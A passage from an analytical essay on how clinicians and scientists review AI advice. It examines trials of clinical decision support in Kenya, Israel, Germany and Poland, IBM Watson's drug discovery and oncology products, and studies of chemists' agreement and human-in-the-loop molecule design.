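Both figures fit a simpler explanation, that clinicians mostly stuck to their original plans. In 362 visits, they continued with a risky plan despite helpful guidance from the AI. Officers did much the same with the red alerts in the later trial, setting aside a great deal of safe advice. The panel's follow-up found no patients harmed by the AI's bad recommendations, but the study had no comparison group, so it can't show how patients would have fared without the tool.

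Clinicians told Obong'o and colleagues that the AI sometimes recommended drugs they couldn't get in Kenya and mistook a local cough syrup for an antibiotic. Agweyu and colleagues suspect that such errors, although rare, made clinicians less willing to accept its good advice. A user who has seen a tool make a silly mistake can reasonably trust it less, but the mistake may be a poor guide to the quality of its advice on an unrelated case.

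### Late in the shift

Doctors in an Israeli emergency department used an AI system less as their shifts went on. The system, SHAKED, combines several language models and gathers information about a patient to help the doctor decide what to do next. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a four-week trial, published in Nature Medicine, with 1,138 patients in two parallel units, one of which had the system. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate. Yet doctors' use of the system fell from 68% to 30% of opportunities during the study, and patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units.

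The odds that a doctor would open the system fell by 28% with each extra hour on shift. At that rate, a doctor with a 60% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have a 29% chance after four hours and a 10% chance after eight.

Yesil blames fatigue, which is plausible, but there are other possible explanations. Late in a shift, a doctor may have more patients whose tests and treatment are already under way, and so need less advice about them. The decline over the four weeks may partly reflect novelty wearing off. Doctors also remained selective. Their odds of using the system were about three times as high when they were dealing with a radiology consultation, and they may have learned when using it was worth the effort.

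Whatever the cause, the hospital could at least see that doctors had stopped opening SHAKED. When a doctor must approve an AI's draft before anyone can act on it, a tired doctor can't skip the tool, but she can approve the draft without reading it properly, and the records would still show a human review for every patient. Hospitals that rely on approvals should therefore check how long reviewers take and how often they change drafts at different hours, although a quick approval of a good draft does not prove carelessness.

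### An alert for the radiologist who sees nothing

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) report the results of the German PRAIM study in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, which covers 463,094 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and radiologists decided for each one whether to use AI. The software marked scans it classified as normal. If a radiologist called a scan normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to look again.

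The alert appeared for 3,959 (1.5%) of the 260,739 women whose mammograms at least one radiologist had read with the AI. Radiologists changed their assessment in 1,077 of these cases. Doctors called 541 of the women back for further tests and found cancer in 204. Because the alert appeared rarely and let radiologists form their own opinion first, it is much easier to tolerate than a sepsis alarm that is wrong many times a day.

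Radiologists rejected the other 2,882 alerts, nearly three quarters of the total. Most of the rejections were probably right, since even among the alerts they accepted, only about a fifth led to a cancer diagnosis. But researchers would have to follow the women for years to know how many cancers the radiologists dismissed. We also can't credit the alerts with all 204 diagnoses, because the second radiologist might have found some of those cancers anyway.

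Screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it. The alerts could account for at most about 0.8 of the 1.0 additional cancers found per 1,000 women.

This comparison depends on why radiologists chose to use the AI. If they tended to open it for mammograms that already looked worrying, the AI group would contain more cancers whether or not the AI helped to find them. If they used it mainly to get through normal mammograms quickly, the AI would look worse than it is. More skilled radiologists might also have used it more or less often than others. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for which radiologists read each mammogram and for the AI's assessment of it. After adjustment, the detection rate was 17.6% higher with the AI, with a plausible range of 5.7% to 30.8%.

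The adjustment can't account for unrecorded reasons for using the AI, such as a radiologist glancing at an image and deciding that she wanted help. MASAI, which assigned women at random, also found more cancers with AI. That is reassuring, but MASAI used the AI differently, so it can't confirm the size of the effect in PRAIM.

### Colonoscopy without the AI

Using an AI for a long time might make reviewers worse at their jobs. שחף (2026), in *בני אדם טועים יותר*, quotes the neurologist Shahar Shelly, who developed SHAKED, on this worry. Shelly compares relying on AI to using a navigation app, which he thinks has clearly made people worse at finding their way, and proposes leaving one step of the reasoning for the doctor to complete. He is concerned about this even though he thinks people make many more mistakes than such systems do.

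The best-known evidence of such deskilling is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a study of four Polish centres that introduced AI for finding polyps at the end of 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used the AI. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

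| | Examinations | Patients in whom the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived, without AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After the AI arrived, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After the AI arrived, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The rate at which doctors detected polyps without the software fell by six percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. One interpretation is that they had come to rely on the software to point out polyps and searched less carefully when it was off.

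The last row of the table weakens the deskilling interpretation. In randomized trials, this kind of software raised detection by nine to 14 percentage points. Yet the Polish doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients with the AI than they had without it a few months earlier. Deskilling should mainly hurt doctors when the AI is off, so something else may have lowered detection both with and without it. The patients could have been at lower risk, or the doctors could have been busier. A before-and-after study can't separate these causes from the effect of introducing the AI. A comparison with centres that never introduced it would have shown whether detection was falling there too.

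It is also possible that the AI helped little at these centres and that doctors did become less attentive. Even then, three months is a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. A change of habit seems more likely, and the old habit might return after a few weeks without the software. The study did not test this.

Whether the AI looks useful depends on which unaided rate it is compared with. The rate with AI was about three percentage points higher than the 22.4% doctors achieved without it at the time, but about three points lower than the 28.4% they had achieved before. If AI does erode skill, a hospital that compares doctors' current results with and without it will overstate the benefit of buying the software.

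Sánchez, who searched the literature up to August 2026, still bases his discussion of skill loss in colonoscopy on this one study and treats it as a signal that needs confirming. That seems right. The result is a good reason to keep measuring what doctors can do unaided, but it doesn't justify assuming that they will lose a fifth of their ability within three months.

### What clinicians say about time and responsibility

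Clinicians disagree about whether AI saves time. Of those Obong'o and colleagues interviewed in Kenya, nine thought it could lengthen a consultation because they had to enter detailed notes and wait for an answer, while thirteen said it saved them from looking for a colleague to ask. Clinicians overwhelmingly chose the short form of advice over the detailed form, which by September accounted for less than a tenth of the visits with AI. A reviewer with patients waiting wants to know what to do, and the reasoning she would need to challenge the advice takes longer to read.

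Dutch clinicians had similar priorities. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalyzed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts. The experts focused on technical characteristics and performance figures, while the clinicians wanted to know how to use an output and what to do about it. Clinicians also reported little legal or organizational support for responding when the AI was uncertain or wrong, and they mostly left trust and accountability to their institutions. This leaves a gap if the institution relies on the clinician to catch the errors.

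In *Electronic Diagnostic Support in Emergency Physician Triage*, emergency physicians tried a diagnostic aid that was actually a researcher imitating an automated system. They were happy for it to use the patient's record but insisted that its suggestions not be saved there. One likely reason is that a written suggestion could later be used against a doctor who had sensibly rejected it. But a hospital that doesn't store the advice can't find out how often its doctors override the AI, or whether they are right to do so.

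The same physicians tended not to see themselves as clinicians who would benefit from the aid. The Kenyan clinicians who skipped familiar cases made a similar judgement about their patients. Interviews are good at revealing such beliefs, but they can't show whether they are correct. Small groups of volunteers may also be more interested in AI, or more annoyed by it, than their colleagues.

### Hospital records and laboratory experiments

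A laboratory experiment would not have shown how use of SHAKED declined over a shift, because participants are rarely in their ninth hour of work with other patients waiting, and they can't ignore the AI for most of the day, as clinicians can. Routine records capture this behavior across hundreds of thousands of visits, in which the system's errors occur at their real rate. If someone checks, the records can also show that a model works at one hospital and fails at another.

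In an experiment, researchers know every right answer and can give the same case to doctors with and without the AI, so they don't have to guess why one doctor used it and another didn't.

A hospital can use part of this method by switching the AI off for a random share of its patients. Comparing doctors' results with and without the AI would show what it currently adds, and a decline in the unaided results over the years would be an early sign of deskilling. For colonoscopy, the usual sample-size formula shows that a hospital would need about 820 unaided examinations in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%. A centre that does 1,000 examinations a month and switches the AI off for a fifth of them would need about four months per period. Centres without AI would still be a useful comparison, in case the patients changed.

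A hospital can't plant dangerous advice in the care of real patients to see whether doctors reject it. It could, however, add old scans with known diagnoses and altered AI readings to a radiologist's ordinary worklist, as long as the results never reached a patient's record. She would review them under her normal workload, without knowing which scans were part of the test.

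## The case of IBM Watson in drug discovery and cancer care

IBM's Watson won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and IBM then put the name on a range of medical products. Two of these products advised experts, who decided whether to act. Watson for Drug Discovery helped researchers choose what to investigate, and Watson for Oncology recommended treatments to cancer doctors. For both, experts also chose the examples that defined a good answer, so they did much of their work before there was any output to review.

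### How Watson ranked proteins

Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) destroys the nerve cells that control movement and usually kills within two to five years of diagnosis. Mutations in several RNA-binding proteins, which help cells process their genetic instructions, cause some cases. In *Artificial intelligence in neurodegenerative disease research*, Bakkar, Kovalik and colleagues (2017), from the Barrow Neurological Institute in Phoenix and IBM, used Watson to look for other RNA-binding proteins that might be involved in ALS.

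The researchers gave Watson 11 RNA-binding proteins with mutations known to cause ALS. The software then ranked 1,467 others, all of which appeared in at least one abstract published by the end of 2015. It had no data on the proteins themselves, only on what scientists had written about them. The pseudocode that Bakkar and colleagues published with the study shows how it worked:

1. Collect the abstracts about each protein and find the 25,000 most frequent words and two-word phrases in the whole collection.
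2. Give each protein a profile of how much more common each term is in its own abstracts than in the collection. A term found in 10% of a protein's abstracts and 2% of all abstracts scores five.
3. Link each protein to the 38 or so proteins with the most similar profiles.
4. Give the known ALS proteins a starting score of 1 and all the others 0, then let the scores spread along the links.

The final scores are those that make this total as small as possible:

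sum over proteins of (final score − starting score)² + μ × sum over links of (difference between the two linked scores)²

The first part keeps scores close to their starting values, and the second pulls linked proteins towards the same score. The constant *μ* sets the balance between the two. A candidate ranks near the top if many of its neighbours are known ALS proteins or neighbours of known ALS proteins.

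The ranking therefore depends heavily on which proteins count as known. The study's introduction lists 11 RNA-binding proteins with genetic links to ALS, but the set that Watson received omitted three of them and included three others. The researchers also left out proteins that looked abnormal in patients but had no known mutation. Another group of ALS experts could reasonably have made a different list and got a different ranking.

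### Testing the ranking on old papers

Bakkar and colleagues first removed each of the 11 known proteins in turn and checked where Watson ranked it. Ten ranked in the top 8%, and the other, angiogenin, ranked 713th. This was probably a fairly easy test, because by 2015 many abstracts about these proteins would have mentioned ALS.

A harder test used only papers published before 2013 and the eight proteins with known ALS mutations at that time. Over the next few years, scientists reported mutations in four more. Watson had ranked those four 1st, 50th, 89th and 165th out of more than 1,400 proteins. Their average rank in a random order would have been around 700, so Watson's ranking was clearly better than chance. But a laboratory that tested only the top ten would have found just one of the four, along with a protein that scientists later linked to ALS without finding a mutation. It would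 have had to test 165 candidates to find all four.

### Ten proteins in the laboratory

The researchers then took the top ten proteins from the full ranking. Earlier studies had found two of them altered in ALS patients, so the team examined the other eight. They compared brain and spinal cord tissue from people who had died with ALS and people who had died without a neurological disease, and also tested nerve cells grown from patients' stem cells. They measured each protein's location in the cell, its amount, and the amount of the corresponding RNA. They counted a protein as altered if at least two methods showed a significant difference.

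| Result | Proteins |
|---|---|
| Altered, with no earlier link to ALS | hnRNPU, Syncrip, RBMS3, NUPL2, Caprin-1 |
| Already linked to ALS | RBM45, SRSF2, MTHFSD |
| Did not meet the standard | hnRNPH2, RBM6 |

Bakkar and colleagues describe this result as eight out of ten. Five out of seven is a fairer measure of prediction, because scientists had already linked three of the ten proteins to ALS. Only one method in the new tests found a difference in SRSF2, one of those three.

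As controls, the team examined three proteins from near the bottom of the ranking and found no changes. That is reassuring, but three is very few. The team tested ten proteins in all, seven new candidates and three controls, and if rank made no difference and five of the ten were altered by chance, all five would still be among the seven candidates about one time in 12. The controls were also an easy contrast, because they do a different job in the cell from most known ALS proteins. Nobody tested proteins from the middle of the list.

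Bakkar and colleagues calculate that even if a fifth of all RNA-binding proteins were altered in ALS, the probability of getting eight out of ten by luck would be less than one in 10,000. But nobody knows the true share. Each protein went through up to eight comparisons, some with only three or four control samples, so there were many opportunities for a protein to appear altered by chance. If half of all RNA-binding proteins would appear altered in such a search, seven picked at random would include at least five "altered" ones about 23% of the time. Testing a random sample of RNA-binding proteins in the same way would have shown how common such results are.

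The study also didn't compare Watson with an expert. Without Watson, the team would presumably have used its own knowledge to choose ten proteins. It could also have tested all 1,500 individually, but as Robert Bowser, who led the research, says in LabMedica's *Five New Genes Identified for ALS*, that would have taken much longer. Four of the eight proteins the team tested were already in the supplementary tables of earlier papers as possible partners of known ALS proteins. An ALS specialist had access to those tables, which Watson didn't have because it used only abstracts.

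The researchers tested every protein in Watson's top ten that lacked earlier tissue evidence, without using expert judgement to rule any out. Two failed in the laboratory tests. One of them, hnRNPH2, probably ranked sixth because the software confused it with a protein of nearly the same name that did have a link to ALS. A biologist who checked why it ranked so high might have caught the error before the experiments.

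Reviewing the top ten could not have caught the opposite error, which is ranking a relevant protein too low. In 2016, another team reported that a protein called DDX58 was altered in ALS. Watson had ranked it 769th, because scientists mostly write about DDX58 as a sensor of viral infection. A method that looks for proteins resembling those already linked to a disease will tend to miss any that are involved for a new reason.

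### From an altered protein to a drug

Barrow's announcement, carried by Medical Xpress (2017), said the experiments validated "five new genes linked to" ALS. The team had found changes in the amount or location of proteins and RNA. It found no ALS-linked mutations in the top ten genes when it searched public genetic data.

An inherited mutation is present before the disease starts, so it can be a cause, but a change found in tissue after death might be a cause, a result of the damage, or a protective response. Watson's top candidate, hnRNPU, was more abundant in the motor neurons of many patients, and earlier work in cultured cells had shown that it affects how toxic another ALS protein is. If the extra hnRNPU is protective, a drug that blocks it would make the disease worse. It is also unclear whether a drug should raise or lower hnRNPU, because in the cerebellum patients had less of the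 RNA for hnRNPU but tended to have more of the protein.

To validate hnRNPU as a drug target, researchers would have to show that raising or lowering it slows the disease in cells and animals. To develop a treatment, they would then have to find a molecule that does this safely and show that it helps patients. Some later AI drug programmes have got much further in this process.

### Why IBM stopped selling it

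Pharma Manufacturing's *IBM pulling the plug on Watson AI sales for drug discovery* (2019) dates Watson for Drug Discovery to 2014. In April 2019, the medical news site STAT reported that IBM was halting development and sales of the product because of "lackluster financial performance", according to KFF Health News' *Ups And Downs Of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). IBM disputed this description, saying in a statement, "We are not discontinuing our Watson for Drug Discovery offering" (SiliconANGLE's *IBM stops new sales of its AI-based Watson Health Drug Discovery platform*, 2019). Existing customers could keep using the service, but IBM would not sell it to new ones. A spokesman told STAT that the company saw "an even greater market need" in clinical development, when companies test drugs in people (Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM stops development, sales of Watson for Drug Discovery*).

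The two accounts mostly describe the same decision, and neither implies that the rankings were bad. Getting from a protein to an approved drug usually takes much longer than five years, so customers had to decide whether to keep paying before they could know if Watson had helped them find a good protein. A useful product could have failed because of price, competition or impatience. The handful of altered proteins doesn't show that the product was worth buying, either.

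Pharma Manufacturing also says that the system drew criticism in 2018 for giving erroneous treatment recommendations for fake cancer patients. Those recommendations came from Watson for Oncology, a different product that worked differently.

### Who taught Watson for Oncology

Watson for Oncology took a patient's details and sorted possible treatments into recommended, worth considering and not recommended. A 2017 STAT investigation, republished in Scientific American as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, found that these recommendations came entirely from training by about two dozen doctors at one hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York.

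STAT's reporters watched three oncologists from Memorial Sloan Kettering and five IBM engineers train Watson on bladder cancer. The group had to decide what the software should recommend when the cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. One of the doctors said that removing the bladder seldom cures such patients and that there was little evidence for the alternatives, but each option needed a colour rating. The training did not take into account how long patients lived after each treatment. A green rating therefore meant that the hospital's doctors would choose the treatment, not necessarily that patients do best on it.

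The software also displayed published studies beside its recommendations, but it had not derived the recommendations from them. Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea, said that for patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes, Watson sometimes recommended a drug he normally used only after such spread, and supported it with a study of patients whose cancer had spread. Kang could tell from reading the study that it didn't apply to these patients, but he had no way to find out why Watson had recommended the drug.

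In July 2018, STAT reported on internal IBM slides that attributed Watson's bad recommendations to poor training. The engineers had used a small number of invented patients, and the advice reflected the views of a few specialists for each type of cancer (KFF Health News). Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that it had started with real patients' data, and that IBM later switched to invented cases because treatment standards change so quickly that old cases reflect outdated treatments. This argument is reasonable, but it leaves the software with no evidence beyond those specialists' opinions. Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018) adds that, according to the slides, IBM had set the number of cases "without statistical input".

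In the slides' best-known example, Watson recommended a drug for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and signs of severe bleeding. The drug carried the strongest type of US warning against use in patients with serious bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering believed that this and similar recommendations had come up in testing and that no real patient had received them. STAT reported no deaths from hospitals' use of the software, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, STAT report finds*. IBM's specialists and customers had evidently caught some dangerous advice, but we can't tell from the slides how much they missed.

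IBM's project with the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston was separate, so its collapse is weak evidence about the quality of these recommendations. The partners announced their Oncology Expert Advisor in October 2013 and had put it on hold by the end of 2016, after it had cost more than $62.1 million (Becker's Hospital Review's *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership*). It was meant to analyze the records of lung cancer and leukaemia patients to help doctors offer advice and match patients with clinical trials, according to ITPro's *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (2017). An audit found that MD Anderson had skirted its university's purchasing rules (The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin's abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn't follow standard procedures* (2017)).

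Lynda Chin, who led the project, told STAT that her team spent many hours getting the software to handle the abbreviations, errors and shorthand in medical records. Watson for Oncology had a similar problem. IBM said that a clinician had to verify any data the software extracted from a record, and at Jupiter Medical Center in Florida a nurse spent about 90 minutes a week typing in patients' details. A doctor reviewing the software's advice also had to trust the data behind it.

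### What agreement with doctors measures

Most research on Watson for Oncology measured concordance, the share of cases in which the software agreed with doctors. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 such studies. In one Chinese study, concordance ranged from 12% of 42 stomach cancers to 96% of 24 ovarian cancers. Concordance also depends on what counts as agreement. In a study of 310 lung cancer patients, doctors and Watson agreed 85% of the time, but the doctors' choice was one of Watson's green (recommended) options only 35% of the time.

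Even a perfectly defined concordance rate would not measure whether the advice was right. Suppose doctors choose the best treatment for 70 of 100 patients. Software that copied them exactly would have 100% concordance but be wrong about 30 patients. Software that chose the best treatment for 90 patients would have a lower concordance, at most 80%, because it could agree with the doctors only on the 70 patients they got right and on ten for whom both made the same mistake.

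Concordance also doesn't measure benefit, because a doctor who already plans to give the recommended treatment will give it with or without the software. At Jupiter, STAT's reporters saw Watson recommend a chemotherapy that the oncologists had already chosen for a 73-year-old patient with lung cancer. One oncologist said the accompanying articles gave him more confidence, but the patient's treatment didn't change.

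Concordance can also change for reasons unrelated to the software. Wu and colleagues report that in South Korea, concordance for advanced colorectal cancer fell from 64.2% to 20.3% after the health system began to pay for biologic drugs. Doctors started prescribing them, while Watson kept recommending older regimens. The doctors were probably right, but the fall doesn't show that, because concordance would have fallen just as far if they had all switched to something worse.

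In *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions*, Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues (2021) paired Watson's green recommendations with the treatments that doctors at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Thailand had chosen without seeing Watson's advice. When the two differed, a panel of the hospital's oncologists rated both without knowing which was Watson's.

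| Panel's verdict | Treatment pairs |
|---|---|
| Identical, so the panel did not review them | 166 |
| Both acceptable | 53 |
| Only the doctors' treatment acceptable | 47 |
| Only Watson's treatment acceptable | 19 |
| Neither acceptable | 28 |

Suwanvecho and colleagues report that 70% of Watson's treatment options were acceptable, but most of those were identical to the doctors' choices, and nobody reviewed them. In the 147 pairs that a panel did review, it accepted Watson's treatment in 49% and the doctors' in 68%. IBM paid for the study, which left out patients for whom Watson's recommended treatments weren't available in Thailand.

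One case shows why the identical pairs needed checking too. The doctors chose the drug fluorouracil with radiation for a patient with stage III rectal cancer. Watson recommended the same treatment after a course of fluorouracil and leucovorin. The panel rejected both plans as out of date. If Watson had left out the first course, the two plans would have matched, and the study would have counted the outdated treatment as a success.

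The doctors chose the treatments in 2017 or 2018, and the panel judged them in 2019 by whether they complied with the hospital's practices, which may have changed in between. So this too measured agreement, although with experienced doctors who couldn't favour their own side.

A few studies found that patients lived longer when their treatment matched Watson's advice. According to Wu and colleagues, average survival in the stomach cancer study *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2020) was 30.0 months with matching treatment and 16.4 months without. But doctors often depart from standard advice because a patient is very ill. *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and Multidisciplinary Teams in Colorectal Cancer* found that doctors and Watson agreed on treatment for 87.5% of stage I patients and 47.1% of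 stage IV patients. About a third of the patients with matching treatment had stage III or IV cancer, compared with nearly two thirds of the rest. Those with matching treatment would therefore be expected to live longer even if Watson's advice were worthless. Researchers can adjust for stage but, as in the TREWS study, they can't adjust for factors missing from the records.

### The doctors who could check it

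Memorial Sloan Kettering responded to the reports of unsafe advice by saying that the software was meant to supplement the treating physician's judgement, not replace it. How well this protects patients depends on the physician. Oncologists at one Danish hospital agreed with Watson in only about 33% of cases, thought it put too much weight on American studies, and dropped it. At a hospital in Mongolia with no cancer specialists, doctors followed its suggestions nearly 100% of the time.

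The Mongolian patients may well have gained the most, since their alternative was a generalist with little or no cancer training. But their doctors were also the least able to recognise a dangerous recommendation. Specialists could recognise one, but many learned little from the software. Doctors at Bumrungrad who had added their own treatments to the system saw no point in having it recommend those treatments back to them.

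A US study in Wu and colleagues' review shows the same split. Breast cancer experts agreed with Watson 80.8% of the time whether or not they saw its advice. Among doctors new to breast cancer, agreement rose from 62.5% without the advice to 87.9% with it, higher than among the experts. Much of that rise may have been improvement, but the novices may also have accepted some advice that an expert would have rejected.

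Suwanvecho and colleagues cite a study in which a team of specialists using Watson for high-risk breast cancer changed its decision in 5% of cases, and the share of decisions that followed guidelines rose from 89% to 97%. The two figures must describe different sets of cases, because changing 5% of decisions can't raise adherence by eight percentage points. Still, this is closer to the right kind of evidence than concordance, because it measures changes in doctors' decisions. The next step would have been to measure whether their patients did better.

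## Expert judgement and laboratory tests in AI drug discovery

In drug discovery, laboratory tests come after the reviewer's decision and before any patient is treated. A doctor who accepts a wrong treatment recommendation may harm someone the same day, while a biologist who accepts the wrong protein mostly wastes money and months of work. The tests catch many mistakes no matter who made them, so they protect patients even when the review is careless, but they also make it hard to tell whether careful review achieves anything.

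### From a ranked protein to a patient

Rentosertib, a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), has gone through most of the process. IPF scars the lungs, and half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine (2026), the company that developed the drug, says that one of its AI systems identified the target, a protein called TNIK that plays a part in scarring, and that another designed a molecule to block it. People make decisions at every stage of such a project, and most stages include a test that can expose a mistake:

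| Stage | What a person decides | What can expose a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Target choice | Which of the AI's ranked proteins to pursue | Changing the protein's activity in diseased cells |
| Molecule design | Which properties to aim for and which designs to make | Little except other computer predictions |
| Synthesis | How to make the chosen molecules | A molecule that nobody can make, or that falls apart |
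| Assays (tests on proteins or cells) | Which results justify going on | Weak binding, or damage to healthy cells |
| Animal studies | Which animals and doses to use | Poisoning, or no effect on the disease |
| Human trials | Whom to treat, at what dose, and what to measure | Side effects, or patients who do no better than on placebo |

Tests at the first stage can be informative. Eaton (2026), in *BMS, insitro add two more targets to AI-powered ALS partnership*, describes two possible ALS targets that the company insitro found with AI for the drugmaker Bristol Myers Squibb. Unlike the team that used Watson to study ALS, insitro altered the targets' activity in nerve cells grown from stem cells, and several signs of the disease reversed. But insitro ran these tests itself and hasn't named the targets. Tests on cells also can't show whether a patient would live longer.

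A drug aimed at the wrong target can pass most of the later tests. A molecule may be easy to make, bind tightly to its protein and cause no harm in animals, yet still not help patients because the protein doesn't drive the disease. Earlier targets for IPF failed in this way, producing no effective treatment in the clinic, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, which describes rentosertib's discovery. Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, reports that Insilico identified TNIK at the end of 2019 and expects the first results from its phase 3 trial in December 2029. Finding out whether TNIK was the right target may therefore take ten years.

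King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, argues that science suits AI partly because "nature is honest", meaning that results may be noisy but nobody is trying to deceive the experimenter. This gives the laboratory an advantage over the clinic, where doctors often never learn whether they were right. But an experiment shows only what happens under the conditions people chose for it.

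The value of an expert's review before testing depends on how many tests the laboratory can run. Suppose an AI designs 100 molecules, of which ten would work. A chemist rejects 45 of the 90 bad ones and, by mistake, two of the ten good ones. If the laboratory can test only 20, it will find about three good molecules among those she kept, compared with two if it had picked 20 of the original 100 at random. If it can test all 100, her review saves 47 tests but loses two good molecules. Insilico Medicine says that it makes and tests 60 to 200 molecules per programme. Software can design far more than that, so somebody has to choose which ones to make.

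### How far chemists agree

Kutchukian, Vasilyeva and colleagues (2012), in *Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist*, asked 19 chemists to review about 4,000 fragments, small molecules that chemists build up into drugs, and pick those they would be willing to develop. One chemist accepted 7% of them and another 97%. At least three quarters of the chemists agreed on only 313 fragments, about 8%, and they rejected 265 of those. If this is typical, chemists may be more useful for rejecting bad molecules than for choosing good ones.

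The researchers scored the similarity between two sets of choices from 0 to 1. Chemists averaged 0.52 when they judged the same fragments twice, but 0.28 when compared with one another. Two people picking fragments at random would score about 0.33 if each picked 45%, the chemists' average rate, and about 0.23 if one picked 20% and the other 70%. The chemists therefore seem to have agreed little more than they would by chance, partly because some were much choosier than others.

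The chemists also misjudged how they had chosen. They named about eight criteria on average, but models fitted to each chemist's choices needed only about two. One chemist didn't mention size, which was the best predictor of that chemist's decisions. The models may have missed criteria that mattered only occasionally, although they could detect at least four criteria in a check with simulated choices. If a company asks chemists why they overrode an AI, their answers may well be sincere but wrong.

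Asking chemists to choose between two molecules avoids the problem that some chemists are choosier than others. Choung, Vianello and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*, collected more than 5,000 such choices from 35 chemists at the drug company Novartis. The chemists imagined an early project in which they could follow up only one molecule of the two. In two preliminary rounds, with 9 and then 14 chemists, everyone judged the same 200 pairs and saw 20 of them again.

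Choung and colleagues measured agreement by kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.40 between chemists in the first round and 0.32 in the second, and about 0.60 when a chemist judged the same pair of molecules twice. If guessing would produce 50% agreement, two chemists picked the same molecule in about 70% of pairs in the first round and 66% in the second, and a chemist repeated her own choice about 80% of the time.

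These figures limit how accurate the chemists can have been. If one molecule in each pair really was the better choice, then whenever two chemists disagree, one of them is wrong. Chemists who agree on 70% of pairs can therefore be right at most 85% of the time on average, even if they are always right when they agree. Agreement doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy, because they could share the same mistaken preferences.

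Kutchukian and colleagues point out that there may be no single right answer, since several molecules can become drugs for the same target. This is a fair defence of the chemists, but it also means that one chemist's dislike is a weak reason to drop a molecule. Neither study tested whether the molecules chemists preferred did better in the laboratory.

### Teaching software the chemists' taste

Choung and colleagues used the 5,000 choices to train a model that gives every molecule a score. If a higher score is better, the chance that a chemist prefers molecule *i* to molecule *j* depends only on the gap between their scores:

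P(*i* preferred to *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead gives 73%. The model's area under the curve was 0.60 with 1,000 choices, which is not far above guessing, and rose to above 0.74 with 5,000.

Novartis already uses the score in several projects to filter molecules without a chemist examining each one. The score reflects the chemists' general preferences, not their judgement of the particular molecule. *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities* uses 1,000 of the same pairs to test whether language models share those preferences. As with Watson's concordance studies, agreement with the chemists wouldn't show that the molecules work.

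The score can also guide software that designs molecules. Its errors matter more there, because a search for the best score tends to find molecules that the model overrates. When Choung and colleagues let the search go beyond the range of scores in their data, it began to produce odd and chemically invalid molecules. They found it useful to limit the search or stop it earlier.

Another remedy is to ask chemists about the software's designs as it goes along. This is a form of active learning, which *PegaPlus* explains as choosing informative examples for a person or a laboratory to label, so that the model needs fewer of them. Nahal, Menke and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop active learning for goal-oriented molecule generation*, tried it on molecules that bind to DRD2, a receptor for dopamine. They began with a predictor made of 200 decision trees and trained on 240 molecules, 62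 of them active. With real chemists, the procedure was as follows:

1. A neural network writes molecules as strings of characters and adjusts itself to produce ones that score well. The score combines predicted binding to DRD2, a low risk of disturbing the heart's rhythm, and a standard measure of how much a molecule resembles a drug.
2. From the molecules it predicts will bind, the software picks ten to show the chemist. It chooses those whose labels should most reduce the predictor's uncertainty about the 1,000 most promising molecules.
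3. For each molecule, the chemist moves a slider from 0 to 100 to show how strongly she agrees that it will bind. A setting of 90 counts as "active" with a weight of 0.9, and a setting of 40 counts as "inactive" with a weight of 0.6.
4. The software retrains the predictor on the original data and the chemist's answers, then picks the next ten.
5. After five batches, the network goes back to designing molecules, now with the improved predictor. The chemist does three such rounds and gives 150 answers in all.

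Retraining looks for the predictor that makes this sum as small as possible:

average error on the original molecules + average of (weight × error) on the chemist's molecules

As written, this rule gives ten confident answers nearly as much weight as all 240 original molecules, so a chemist's mistakes could do a lot of damage. A chemist who has no opinion and leaves the slider at 50 still adds an answer with half the weight of a certain one.

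Nahal and colleagues first tested the method on simulated chemists. A separate computer model of DRD2 binding served as the truth, and the simulated chemists repeated its answers with random errors added. On a simpler task that considered only binding, the average gap between the predicted and "true" scores fell from 0.61 without feedback to 0.23 with fairly noisy feedback.

They then used three real chemists, all co-authors of the study. The figures below are averages for the 500 top-scoring molecules. The computer model's output was again treated as the correct answer, since nobody made the molecules or tested them in a laboratory.

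| Feedback from | Predicted binding score | "True" binding score | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Chemist 1 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Chemist 2 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Chemist 3 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.10 |

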